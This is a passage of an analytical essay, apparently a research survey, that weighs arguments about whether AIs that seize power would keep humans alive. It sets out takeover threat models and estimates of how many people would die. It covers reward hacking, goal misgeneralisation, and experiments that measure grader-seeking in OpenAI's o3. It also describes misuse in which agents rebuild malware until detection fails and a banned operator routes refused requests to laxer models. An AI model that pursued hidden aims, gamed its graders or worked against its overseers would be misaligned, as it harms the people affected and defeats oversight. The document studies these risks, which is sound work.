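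In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to a related claim by some enthusiasts for faster AI development, that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He replied that the Earth catches about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, the same fraction as $77 out of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that doesn't mean he will, because he would still need a reason to do it.

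Readers complained that the essay ignored Christiano's case. That is a fair criticism in the wider debate, but Yudkowsky says explicitly that the essay targets only the argument from size. The two sides hardly differ on that argument. In the allocation example, a goal with zero weight gets nothing, however few resources it needs, and Christiano doesn't claim otherwise. They disagree about whether the weight would be zero and what a small weight would achieve.

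### What it would cost to spare people

Yudkowsky's figure is for what an AI would give up by leaving the whole planet its sunlight. Keeping only the people alive would take much less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output, not counting farms and everything else that keeps them fed. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* ranks the options by the resources they require. Preserving the Earth takes the most, sheltering people while industry ruins the planet takes less, and keeping people only as digital copies of their brains might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources. An AI might therefore care enough to do one of these but not the others.

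An AI that kept the Earth livable would probably lose the most through delay. Christiano thinks that developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and that avoiding this might slow an AI down by about a month. A month's delay matters to a system with plans for the whole universe because cosmic expansion keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, but only a tiny fraction of them would be lost in that time. Redwood Research also expects a delay of less than a month, and thinks it would very likely be less than a year. It puts the loss at well below a billionth of all the resources that AIs will eventually reach.

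That estimate depends on how patient the AI is. An AI that discounts the future by 1% a year loses about 0.08% of everything it values by waiting a month, which is about 800,000 times more than a billionth. To keep the loss below a billionth, its discount rate would have to be under about 0.0000012% a year. With almost any impatience people would recognise, the AI would lose much more by sparing humans than Christiano estimated. Redwood Research acknowledges the problem but adds that impatient AIs would have less reason to take over and more reason to accept deals.

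An AI might also need resources to protect itself from surviving humans. Soares points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and thinks an AI would find it easier to kill them than to monitor them. Christiano thinks protection would take a negligible share of a very powerful AI's resources, arguing that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make humans almost harmless with less than a trillionth of what it has. A weaker AI in the middle of a takeover might find killing easier, and one that is fighting a rival may be unable to spare a few days. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares expects such fights to be short, because a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

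Keeping humans alive would therefore take very little from an AI that is secure and extremely patient, but could take a lot from any other. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued that an AI that cares a little about humans may not care enough to keep them alive. If the economy is taking the Earth apart, air and food are no longer free, and an AI willing to pay $1 for someone's survival will not buy them a space habitat.

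### Whether it would care at all

Yudkowsky also considers a billionaire who spends at random. If Arnault spent his fortune $77 at a time, he would run out after about two billion purchases, and there are many more than two billion things he could spend $77 on. Similarly, an AI with small preferences scattered at random over everything it could possibly want would be very unlikely to have one for human survival.

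It is hard to know whether they would be scattered at random, because humans wrote much of the text an AI is trained on and judged many of its answers. One reader objected that people would only be asking to keep what they already have, which is a more sympathetic request than a stranger asking for cash. Another imagined a much later AI explaining that humans are just one of its many predecessors, and that if it spared them an Earth, every older generation of AI would want one too. Neither comment is evidence, but the second is a useful warning that people may not stand out to an AI as they do to themselves.

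Christiano's positive case starts from how much humans spend on things that matter little to them. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people spend far more than that on preserving wild places, or on honouring gods they doubt exist. In a separate exchange with Soares, he estimated that humans devote well over a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want. Humans are the only highly intelligent species we have observed, so 90% confidence that AIs will have a million times less kindness would be surprising. Christiano also expects AI preferences to be messy, and a mind with many loosely related preferences has many chances to include a kind one. There is little pressure against such a small preference because it takes almost no resources to satisfy.

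Yudkowsky has countered that human kindness came from many accidents, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours and their use of empathy to predict one another. Christiano replied that if ten separate accidents each pushed humans toward kindness, kindness is easy to arrive at, and that training has its own accidents. For example, developers reward models for seeming kind and train them to imitate people, many of whom are kind.

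Christiano's reply seems right but incomplete, and he concedes a difference between evolution and AI training that could matter a lot. Evolution mostly shaped humans before they became very clever, whereas developers keep training their systems as they get smarter. If kindness ever lowers a system's score in training, more training will tend to remove it.

The gains from trade don't show that an AI would spare people out of self-interest. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, the more productive country saves one hour of work in 26 by trading, and the less productive one saves five in 50. But the calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist. It doesn't show that the weaker country's workers produce more than someone else could produce with their land. Horses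 could still work when cars arrived, but their labour was often worth less than the hay they ate.

Christiano and Redwood Research both take seriously the possibility that an AI would keep people alive because distant aliens might pay for them, or because cooperating with other civilisations is generally good policy. Soares finds it plausible that an AI might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but thinks this offers little comfort to anyone asking whether they will survive.

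### Whether it would be the kind of care people want

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if an AI did care somewhat about humans, it would probably be the wrong kind of care. They distinguish between an AI that has all human values at a low weight and one that has only a few fragments of them. The allocation example describes the first case, where the minor goal is exactly what people want and the only question is whether the system will devote resources to it. In the second case, the system may devote all the necessary resources to its minor goal and still produce something other than what people want.

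Their examples start from an AI that gives a little weight to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, until someone wishes for the end of humanity. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous of them. Or it might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. They use these examples to illustrate how many meanings the phrase has, and expect the actual outcome to be stranger.

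They also doubt that a small preference would stay separate from the AI's other preferences. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, if they could. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans might want to alter them first. Soares similarly argues that an AI will not give existing people even a trillionth of the universe if it can use that share for something similar that it likes better, such as redesigned people. This avoids Christiano's argument that keeping humans alive would take few resources, because the AI would use those resources for something other than the survival of the people who are alive now.

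Christiano thinks this makes ordinary helpfulness sound much rarer than it is. If people tried to help some weaker creatures and found that the creatures hated the proposed help, most would try something else. They would not need a complete theory of what the creatures would want after ideal reflection to see that the creatures did not want to be killed. Soares answered that the harm could come gradually, through steps that the creatures accept one at a time but that lead to an outcome they would have rejected at the start. Still, the exchange moved him somewhat toward thinking that a misaligned AI might keep existing humans alive but warp them.

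Both of them seem to have a point. Refusing to kill people who object is a much simpler kind of care than giving them a good future, and an AI could do the first and still fail at the second. But if an AI can easily acquire small preferences about people, it may acquire unpleasant ones too. One reader asked why an AI that devotes a trillionth of its concern to protecting the weak could not devote another trillionth to enjoying its enemies' suffering. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about humans in ways that conflict with what they want, but saw little in ordinary training that would reward spite.

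### Putting numbers on the dispute

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* tries to combine these considerations, assuming that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power. Its estimates, which the author calls low-effort guesses, start with an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, either from their own preferences or because others would pay them. If they do, the notes give a 20% chance that this motivation is not enough, for example because the AIs are impatient or never get round to acting on it. Large organisations are bad at carrying out small tasks that need few resources but are unrelated to their main work, and the same might be true of an AI. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a 68% chance that the AIs have a small motivation to keep people alive and that it is enough.

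After some adjustments, Redwood Research puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%. It adds 4% for the AI actively wanting to kill people or change them beyond recognition, and about 5% for the violence of the takeover, for a total of roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, about a third of people still die, so the expected death toll is around half of humanity.

One reader who followed the same reasoning could not put the chance of even slight caring above 10 to 15%. The reader argued that if training had made an AI care about people in a way that survived superintelligence, it would have worked well enough to prevent a takeover. Lowering the estimate of slight caring from 85% to 12%, with the rest unchanged, reduces the chance that small motivations save people from industrial expansion from about 70% to about 10%. The disagreement is therefore almost entirely about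 this one input, and no experiment so far has measured how much a superintelligence would care about anything.

The notes also warn against reading too much into the result, because if people survive but AIs hold all the power, people have still lost control of nearly everything. Christiano likewise says that a takeover should be strongly avoided even if nobody dies.

### Small differences in values

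Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, argued in 2022 that small differences between an AI's values and human values need not be catastrophic. People's own values differ, and would probably still differ after long reflection, so a range of values is acceptable. Letting an AI with values in that range decide the future would be no worse, on average, than letting some other human decide it. Incentives may widen the range further, since even very bad people usually behave tolerably when it benefits them, although Grace expects incentives to work less well on more capable systems.

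Grace uses *d* for the distance between human values and the values an AI learns when people train it to share them. Anyone predicting disaster has to show that *d* is too large, not just above zero. More training data should make *d* smaller. Grace allows for one important exception, an AI that only pretends to have the intended values during training and whose real values could be almost anything.

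Yudkowsky argued earlier that value is fragile, so an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty might repeat the same perfect day for ever. Grace answers that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. People may forget a whole component when they write a list from memory, but learning from many examples tends to produce small errors spread over everything.

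In the allocation example, nearly correct weights are enough only if the AI also has the right view of how quickly returns diminish. Suppose a person gives equal weight to justice and joy, with logarithmic returns to each, and an AI also assumes logarithmic returns but uses weights of 45% and 55%. It splits 100 units of effort 45 to 55, and by the person's standards the result is as good as an equal split of 99.5 units. An AI that gave justice no weight would put no effort into it, which in this model is infinitely bad. In this case, Grace is right that a slight shift is very different from an omission. But if the AI with weights of 45% and 55% assumes linear returns, it puts all 100 units into joy, with the same result as if it had left justice out.

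Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement doesn't mention Grace but offers a partial answer. They agree that an AI missing only the love of novelty is implausible, since engineers skilled enough to get that close could probably have avoided the mistake. They worry instead that closeness in training is poor evidence of closeness later, as the maze with red doors illustrates. An AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, and once it has many more options, the outcome it likes best may have no people in it. The comparison with faces is weakest here, because an image generator produces typical faces, while a strong optimiser looks for the extreme case. A search for the image that a face detector scores highest can end with something that no person would call a face.

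Another part of Grace's argument doesn't depend on *d*. Someone who cares only about winning a timed chess game has no reason to spend that time gathering resources, and an AI with short-term goals would have little reason to take over the world. People rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so developers may have little commercial reason to train AIs that do. If an AI with short-term goals did end up in control, though, it would be one of the impatient systems for which waiting even a month for people's sake is a large sacrifice.

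## How effort is divided among many systems and people

Billions of people and many organisations each direct some of the world's AI effort. Premise 3 of the hopeful argument is that none of them will direct powerful AI toward catastrophe, so one exception would make it false. It is more useful to test the weaker claim that people direct only a tiny share of AI effort toward catastrophe, and that this share is too small to cause one.

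### What people use AI for now

Most people ask AI for everyday help. OpenAI has a language model sort a million consumer ChatGPT messages a month by topic, and *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports the results for September 2026. Practical guidance, such as how-to advice, tutoring and fitness tips, made up 28.1% of messages, writing 21.4%, and programming, maths and data analysis together 4.6%. About a third of messages were related to work. People use Anthropic's model Claude for similar things. Anthropic (2026) found that its conversations most often produced explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%).

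These categories describe the kind of help people want, not what they want it for, so even the harmless-sounding ones can include dangerous uses. OpenAI's classifier has labels for computer programming and personal writing, but none for harmful intent. A program for stealing passwords would count as programming, and a scam letter as writing. OpenAI also adds random noise to the figures to protect privacy, and it groups rare work activities together. According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the sample leaves out business accounts and the coding agent Codex, so it probably understates technical use. It also leaves out people who don't let OpenAI train on their conversations, and careful criminals may well be among them.

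Even a classifier built to spot plots would reveal little about very rare ones. Suppose it checked a million messages and found none. The true rate could still be 3 in a million, because at that rate a sample of a million contains no plots about 5% of the time. If people send a billion messages a day, that rate would mean 3,000 plots a day.

Counting messages is also a poor way to measure effort. In Anthropic's data on work conversations, building an app uses over three times as many tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) as the median conversation, while an explanation uses about a fifth as many as the median. One app uses at least as many tokens as 15 explanations, and an agent that works alone for hours can use far more. A kind of use that accounts for few messages could still take a large share of the effort.

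Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but the rate of misuse also depends on how many offenders went undetected. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations by suspected state spies, criminals, spyware vendors and propaganda institutions. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and warns that they are not typical. Most of the people involved seem to have wanted money, secrets or political control rather than a global catastrophe.

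Intentions are hardest to judge in biology, where the stakes may be highest, because the same knowledge can go into a weapon or a vaccine. Anthropic found five cases of work that could have helped develop biological weapons. But the users were working scientists, and according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the company could not say that they meant any harm.

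People therefore already direct AI toward serious harm, but there is no published figure for the share of effort aimed at catastrophe. Even if that share is tiny, premise 3 is reassuring only if so little effort can't achieve much.

### Whether a majority can keep its share of influence

Christiano gave a reason to think so in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He considered a case where misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans, with AIs that work for them, control the other 99%. One might then hope that, on average, at least 99% of the universe's resources would be used for things humans like.

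The argument, which Christiano credits to Jessica Taylor, starts with humans holding 99% of resources and the misaligned AI holding 1%. It then makes the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that whatever strategy the AI uses to gain influence, a human group with equal resources can use a similar one and gain as much. If the humans are divided into 99 groups with 1% each, there are 100 equally matched players competing for a fixed total. By symmetry, each can expect 1% of it, so the humans together can expect 99%.

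The strategy-stealing assumption takes its name from a proof about certain board games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy. They can't both win, so the second player can't have a winning strategy. Some ways of gaining influence are just as easy to copy. If a misaligned AI gets rich by trading shares, an AI that works for humans can make the same kinds of trades and give them the profits. Christiano wants this influence to be flexible because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run and need to be able to decide later how to use it.

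The argument applies whether the hostile 1% is an AI or terrorists who control 1% of the world's AI. If it is right, premise 3 can have exceptions without much harm. But its conclusion is only about averages, so it is compatible with a 1% chance of total disaster. If the terrorists have a 1% chance of taking everything and a 99% chance of getting nothing, everyone else still gets 99% on average.

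Christiano treats the assumption as a plausible default and looks for ways it could fail. He thinks the most obvious is that people may not learn how to make AI work for them as well as a misaligned AI works for itself. If misaligned AI increases its resources by 10% a year and humans increase theirs by 5%, the AI's share grows from 1% to half in about 99 years.

Humans are also easier to hurt. An AI that needs no air or food can threaten to ruin the planet, and humans can't make an equally frightening threat in return. Copying a strategy also doesn't always help, because the symmetry argument assumes a fixed total and some strategies shrink it. If one group releases a deadly virus, a second group can do the same, but that only makes things worse.

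People who care mainly about the near future may not compete at all, because they will spend their resources instead of investing them. Christiano accepts that this could give AIs with long-term goals a one-time advantage, but he is more worried that people will hand resources to a misaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, objected that an AI that respects its users' wishes must also respect their mistakes, while a misaligned AI can plan freely. Humans may also be unable to copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that users' wishes could be as broad as gaining influence to use later, which leaves the AI free to choose the strategy. This answers the objection only if people can trust an AI to carry out plans they don't understand, so it depends on solving the problem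 that Christiano put first.

### Goals that are easy to measure

Even if people keep control of their AI, their effort may not go to what they care about most. Christiano (2019) argues in *What failure looks like* that machine learning will make people better at getting "what we can measure". Trial and error works only when each attempt soon gets a score. A campaign can quickly learn this way which messages persuade voters, but not which ones would help them choose wisely. Measurable goals already attract more effort for this reason, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap because it can make many more attempts.

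One of his examples is the difference between reducing reported crime and preventing crime. A police force that wants fewer robberies might count the reported ones every week. It can try a new patrol pattern on Monday and have the result by Sunday. It could also run a programme that keeps ten-year-olds out of trouble, but the effect on robberies might take a decade to appear. By the time the force learns whether the programme worked, it will have had 520 chances to improve the weekly figure. An AI that predicts the weekly figure could let the force test millions of tactics in that time, but it would still learn about the programme only once. Some of the winning tactics will probably be ways to discourage victims from reporting robberies.

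David Simon, who created the television series *The Wire*, describes something similar in a remark quoted by Silicon Continent. He says that once an American institution has a statistic that can get people promoted, fifty of them will be working to make it look as if things are improving. This is an observation, not a measurement, but it describes how effort can shift to improving the statistic while everyone involved would still prefer less crime, so Premise 3 could be true of every officer in a police force where this happens.

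*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* notes that AI would make this much worse only if the advantage of measurable goals were far larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions. It doubts that the scenario is likely enough to worry about, though it doesn't call its objections decisive. The usage figures give some support to this doubt, since practical guidance is now the largest use of ChatGPT and the quality of advice is hard to measure. But the ratings that people give answers during training measure whether the advice sounded good, which is much easier to find out than whether it worked.

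### Aiming at the worst outcomes

People often work toward health, knowledge or happiness for their own sake. Hardly anyone wants mass suffering for its own sake, and most of the suffering that people cause is a by-product of pursuing something else, such as cheap meat from factory farms. If very unlikely outcomes happen only when someone aims at them, powerful AI should make extremely good futures much more likely than extremely bad ones, because far more people will aim at the good ones.

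Researchers who study "s-risks", the risks of suffering on a cosmic scale, partly agree. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni judges the worst s-risks much less likely than human extinction. But effort can go toward terrible outcomes in several ways, even though few people value those outcomes.

Some people want others to suffer. DiGiovanni's list of possible causes includes malevolent or vengeful actors who gain control of powerful technology, and the systematic cruelty of past dictators is a precedent. Such people are rare, but their number understates their influence because a dictator can direct the effort of a whole state.

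Threats can produce terrible outcomes that nobody values. A threat is most effective when it concerns what the victim most wants to avoid, so someone who only wants money or territory has a reason to look for the outcome the victim would consider worst. If the victim refuses to give in, the threatener may carry out the threat to be believed next time. DiGiovanni argues more generally that an AI could be willing to cause vast suffering without wanting it, if the suffering served its other goals.

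Good intentions can also go wrong through a near miss, in which people specify a value almost correctly. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering imagines an AI that is supposed to maximise a function *V*, which perfectly describes human values. An error flips the sign, so the AI maximises −*V* and creates the worst future it can. An AI built to make paperclips would have no reason to do that. The essay gives a real parallel from 2016, when John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received a fake security warning by email. A campaign aide meant to tell a colleague that the email was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and the hackers got into the account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

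In a less extreme example, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy minds, but it gets the design slightly wrong and the minds are depressed and anxious. Each mind would suffer less than after a sign flip, because the AI is not trying to cause suffering. According to the essay, the risk of near misses will probably rise and then fall as people get better at alignment. The risk is almost zero if nobody tries to give an AI human values, zero if people succeed perfectly, and highest somewhere in between.

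The essay also includes a rough calculation, which assumes that by default the future will contain a millionth of the suffering it could. An AI that opposes suffering can remove at most that millionth, while an AI with a flipped sign would create the full possible amount. On these numbers, giving an AI this goal does more harm than good if the chance of a flip is above one in a million.

The essay itself calls this calculation simplistic, and a sign flip is fairly easy to prevent. Error-correcting memory protects against random hardware faults, and two teams can write the goal separately and compare results. If each team independently gets the sign wrong one time in 10,000, both will get it wrong one time in 100 million. Comparing results would do less to prevent the unhappy minds, because both teams could easily share a mistaken idea of what makes a mind happy.

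### When a small hostile share is enough

Whether a few hostile people can succeed depends on how expensive defence is compared with attack. Let *s* be the hostile share of all effort, and let *d* be the fraction of everyone else's effort that goes into defence. Suppose defenders have to spend *k* units of effort to cancel out one unit of attack. The attack then succeeds if

k × s > d × (1 − s)

If *s* is 1% and everyone else spends all their effort on defence, attackers win only if *k* is above 99. But people have other things to do, and if they spend 5% of their effort on defence, attackers win whenever *k* is above about 5. A hostile 1% therefore looks much less negligible compared with the effort people actually spend on stopping it.

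Computer security often favours the attacker, who needs only one way in. If a company has 1,000 systems and each has a 0.5% chance of containing a serious hole, the chance of at least one hole is 99.3%. To reduce that to 1%, the company would have to make each system about 500 times less likely to contain one.

Anthropic's misuse report describes how AI can add to the attacker's advantage. An espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia had AI agents check whether security products could detect its tools, and rebuild any detected tool until it went unnoticed. Defenders could once slow such a group by learning to recognise its tools, but Anthropic thinks AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, at least in theory. Individual criminals also ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. In one case, criminals broke into a single software provider and took data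 belonging to about 200 of its customers. Defenders can copy part of the attackers' strategy by having their own agents look for vulnerabilities first, but they still have to repair everything they find.

A combination lock favours the defender. Suppose Ben is trying to guess the code to Ann's safe. Each extra digit takes Ann a moment to dial but multiplies Ben's work by ten. With a twenty-digit code and one attempt per second, he would need over a trillion years. Having 99% of the world's effort behind him would not speed this up, because only one person can try the lock at a time, so he would do better to trick Ann into telling him the code.

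Biological weapons fall somewhere in between. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (2026) describes a researcher who used Claude to plan experiments on bird flu. Automatic filters kept the researcher away from Anthropic's most capable models, and the company estimated that the weaker ones gave only limited help. This defence takes little effort, because a developer can apply the same filter to every user, while anyone making a weapon still needs a laboratory and the skill to use it. But in another case, an operator whom Anthropic had banned came back under new identities. When Claude refused a request, the operator's platform passed it to other models with looser safeguards, so one company's filters do little to stop someone who can reach an equally capable model elsewhere. Once someone has released a pathogen, defence takes much more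 effort than attack, because a single release can be enough and the defenders have to protect billions of people.

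## Whether an AI has only the aims it was given

Premise 2 of the hopeful argument is that a powerful AI puts effort only into goals that people directed it toward, because it has no other source of direction. Those goals can be harmful, as when people use AI to steal data or plan a weapon. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argues carefully for a similar claim. His essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* became *The Resource Frame* after a substantial revision in January 2026.

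### The case for premise 2

Every intelligent creature people have met evolved. An animal that can't keep itself alive leaves no descendants, so the drive to survive underlies everything else animals do. Drexler argues that AI developers select for something different. They adjust a model's parameters to reduce its errors on tasks, keep the designs that learn well, and choose data that produces useful behaviour. None of these steps depends on whether a particular system lasts.

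Much of what an animal needs is optional for an AI. An animal has to grow, heal and reproduce by itself, while developers can copy an AI, update it from outside and switch it off for a month. Every robot in a delivery fleet could receive an update based on what each one encountered on the road, so the fleet would keep its knowledge without any robot having a stake in its own future. Training a system to win a game also doesn't train it to want to play often, or to play at all. Drexler concludes that, by default, today's systems apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role.

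Drexler thinks an AI can have only the aims it was given, however capable it is. For a huge project, some models could draft rival plans and others could criticise them. People would choose a plan, further models would carry out its steps with limited authority and budgets, and others would check the results. Each model could be as intelligent as developers could make it, and none would have to pursue the whole project as its own goal.

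The essay also concedes that language models learn from text about people who want to live, gain power and get rich, and can reproduce those patterns in some contexts. Drexler thinks these patterns are easier to change than an animal's drives. He also expects serious harm from selecting systems that please people, as when social media algorithms that maximise engagement leave users addicted and divided. And he accepts that some training methods could produce a system that tries to preserve itself.

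Drexler argues that pessimists have to show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, while he only has to show that some designs stay under control. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks dangerous agency is inevitable. But it doesn't establish premise 2, which is a claim about every powerful AI, including those that companies build to other designs.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, compares training with domestication. Breeders shaped dogs for thousands of years by keeping the animals they liked, without understanding genes or embryos, so Boudry thinks AI can be tame even if developers don't know how it works inside. He contrasts AI systems, which have always been domestic, with a pandemic virus, which has a long history of selection in the wild. He also sees a program as having narrow targets and no self to protect, unlike an evolved creature with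 drives it can't give up. He makes an exception for AI agents that copy themselves and compete, because natural selection could eventually give them drives of their own, and he supports a ban on releasing them.

The comparison with domestication is less reassuring than it seems, because domesticated animals can also pursue aims that nobody bred into them. A sheepdog herds sheep when its owner whistles, but it may also chase cars. A defender of Boudry can answer that the dog inherited this tendency from wolves and that AI has no wild ancestor. But models may acquire similar tendencies from human text, if Drexler is right about the patterns they learn from it.

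Boudry also argues that a language model can't really deceive anyone, because deception serves the deceiver's interests and nothing about the model's future depends on whether the deception works. He may be right about what "deception" means. But an AI doesn't need interests to aim at something in the sense that Deep Blue aimed at checkmate, and premise 2 would be false if an AI aimed even in that sense at something nobody chose.

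Yann LeCun's planning systems, which search for the actions that best meet set objectives within guardrails, would make premise 2 true by design. Suppose a delivery robot chooses the route with the fewest points, counting one point for each minute and 1,000 if it predicts that it will come within a metre of a pedestrian. A six-minute route through a crowd scores 1,006 and a nine-minute detour scores 9, so the robot takes the detour. A more powerful search would still compare routes only by their points.

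The robot still needs to recognise pedestrians, and developers would probably train a network to do that. If the network misses people in wheelchairs, the robot will drive close to them without detecting that it has violated a guardrail. LeCun's design also has little bearing on language models, whose aims, if they have any, come from training and can't be found by reading the code.

### Whether hard tasks require wants

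Nate Soares argued in 2023 that an AI that is good at long, difficult tasks will behave as if it wants things. He counts a system as wanting an outcome if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry to fill itself with apples and plugged itself in, it would be useful to describe it as wanting to, whatever was going on inside.

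Soares argued that nobody can plan a long task completely before starting. If each of twenty steps can turn out in ten ways, a complete plan has to cover 10²⁰ cases. A successful system must therefore respond to each surprise by finding a new way toward the same target. A system that switched targets at every obstacle would rarely reach any of them. Soares added that the target need not be the one that developers trained for or users requested. If it is not, a person trying to switch the system off would be another obstacle to reaching it.

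Paul Christiano objected that Soares was mixing two meanings of "want". A system that is good at finding the action that gets the most X may be just as good at finding the action that gets the most Y. It gets around obstacles to whatever the user asks for, and the user can change what it "wants" by asking for something else. The usual arguments for AI danger depend on a system whose wants people can't control or test. Christiano also thought AI's steady progress on longer tasks, without obvious wants of this kind, should already count as some evidence against Soares. He did expect more capable systems to be more likely to want reward, or something that goes along with it, but because they earn high rewards in many different situations, not because their tasks are longer.

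One reader described how an AI could do a long task without a long-term goal. Developers who want it to finish a six-month project could have a person rate its actions every hour, instead of rewarding the final result. The AI may learn to take actions that look sensible to the rater, without aiming at anything six months away. It is unclear how much worse it would perform than an AI trained on final results.

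Christiano seems right about persistence. A system that gets around every obstacle to reach the target its user set is what premise 2 describes. The premise fails only if the system can pursue a target that nobody chose, and Soares admitted that he had argued even less for that claim.

In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a drive can help achieve a target without matching it. Early humans who pursued hot meals and sharper axes left more descendants, even though their aim was the meals and axes. This mismatch hardly mattered before contraception, and an AI might likewise acquire drives that serve its developers' purposes well until it becomes much more capable. They accept that curing Alzheimer's disease might take little more than good guesses about drugs, but they think curing ageing would take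 a persistent, strategic system.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that evolution is the wrong comparison for AI training. Natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which store nothing the animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in a network. They think training is more like raising a child, who will very probably condemn lending at interest if everyone around them does. They also point out that the misbehaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as blackmail, flattery and antisemitic abuse, looks human rather than alien.

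This weakens the prediction that AI will have bizarre goals. But a human-like aim that nobody gave the system would also make premise 2 false. And direct control over every connection helps only where the training data distinguish the intended aim from other possible aims.

### How training can miss its target

In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the system tries an action, receives a reward, and the learning algorithm then updates each parameter:

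new value = old value + step size × reward × slope

The slope is how fast the log probability of that action rises as the parameter rises. A rewarded action therefore becomes more likely, and the parameters that most influenced it change most. The reward only scales the change, and the network needs no information about the reward. So reward need not become the network's goal, as with the robot and the rubbish bin.

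Langosco and colleagues used a video game called CoinRun to show how such training can go wrong. The agent earned its reward by collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent still ran right. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe this as a famous case of the right output for the wrong reason. It is called goal misgeneralisation, and it is a real example of what happened with the red doors in the imaginary maze.

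Two parameters, *a* and *b*, are enough to reproduce the mistake. Let the agent's tendency to go right be

a × coin + b × direction

The coin signal is +1 when the coin is to the right and −1 when it is to the left. The direction signal shows which way the level runs, and it is always 3 because that is easy to detect. The agent's tendency to go right, t, is *a* times the coin signal plus *b* times the direction signal, and it goes right with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). In every training level the coin is to the right, so each success raises *b* three times as much as *a*. Starting from zero, training might bring them to *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1.5. The tendency is then 5, and the agent goes right 99.3% of the time. If the coin is now on the left, the tendency falls only to 4, and the agent still goes right, away from the coin, 98.2% of the time, although every reward it received was for reaching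 a coin.

Putting the coin in a random place in just a couple of percent of training levels was enough to fix the problem, though somebody has to think of doing this. In the toy model, a successful move toward a coin on the left raises *a* and lowers *b*, which even thousands of ordinary levels can't do.

Redwood Research applies similar reasoning to motives in its behavioural selection model, the source of the earlier example about a coding agent and faulty tests. Training gives more influence to motives that lead to well-rewarded actions, but it can't distinguish between motives that lead to the same actions. The table compares four motives a coding agent might have.

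| Motive | All tests are sound | Some tests are faulty | Nobody is grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write correct code | Full reward | Loses some reward | Writes correct code |
| Pass the tests | Full reward | Full reward | Satisfies any tests it finds |
| Please the grader | Full reward | Full reward | Hard to predict |
| Gain power later | Full reward | Full reward | May work against its overseers |

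Suppose that 2% of tasks have faulty tests, so an agent that only wants to write correct code earns 0.98 on average, while agents with the other motives earn 1. As a rough illustration, let each round of training multiply a motive's influence by its average reward and then rescale the total to 100%. If the intended motive starts with 90% of the influence, it has 54% after 100 rounds and 2% after 300.

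More of the same training can't change the proportions among the other three motives, because they always receive the same reward. If the motive to pass the tests starts with ten times as much influence as the motive to gain power, it also ends with ten times as much. The ratio depends on which motives the model was inclined toward at the start, and so partly on the text it learned from.

In an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, Højmark and colleagues tried to tell some of these motives apart by training two copies of a model on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. The documents for one copy implied that the program grading its code rewards a certain style, while users or developers prefer the opposite. The documents for the other copy implied the reverse. A model that follows the grader will use the style in the first case and avoid it in the second. The "grader gap" is the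 difference between how often the two copies use the style, so if they use it in 80% and 30% of their programs, the gap is 50 percentage points.

The team measured the gap at several stages of a run that trained OpenAI's o3 model for capability, before any safety training. The gap grew during the run, while a similar measure comparing other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed small. Late in the run, the model's honesty also depended much more on what the grader seemed to reward, for instance when finishing a task meant breaking a promise not to use a restricted tool. In another test, the model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but a stray piece of data indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers.

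The team checked the method on a model that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards. The gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A model can therefore come to aim at reward, even though the update rule doesn't require it to. The method doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval to gain influence later.

### Counting the possible goals

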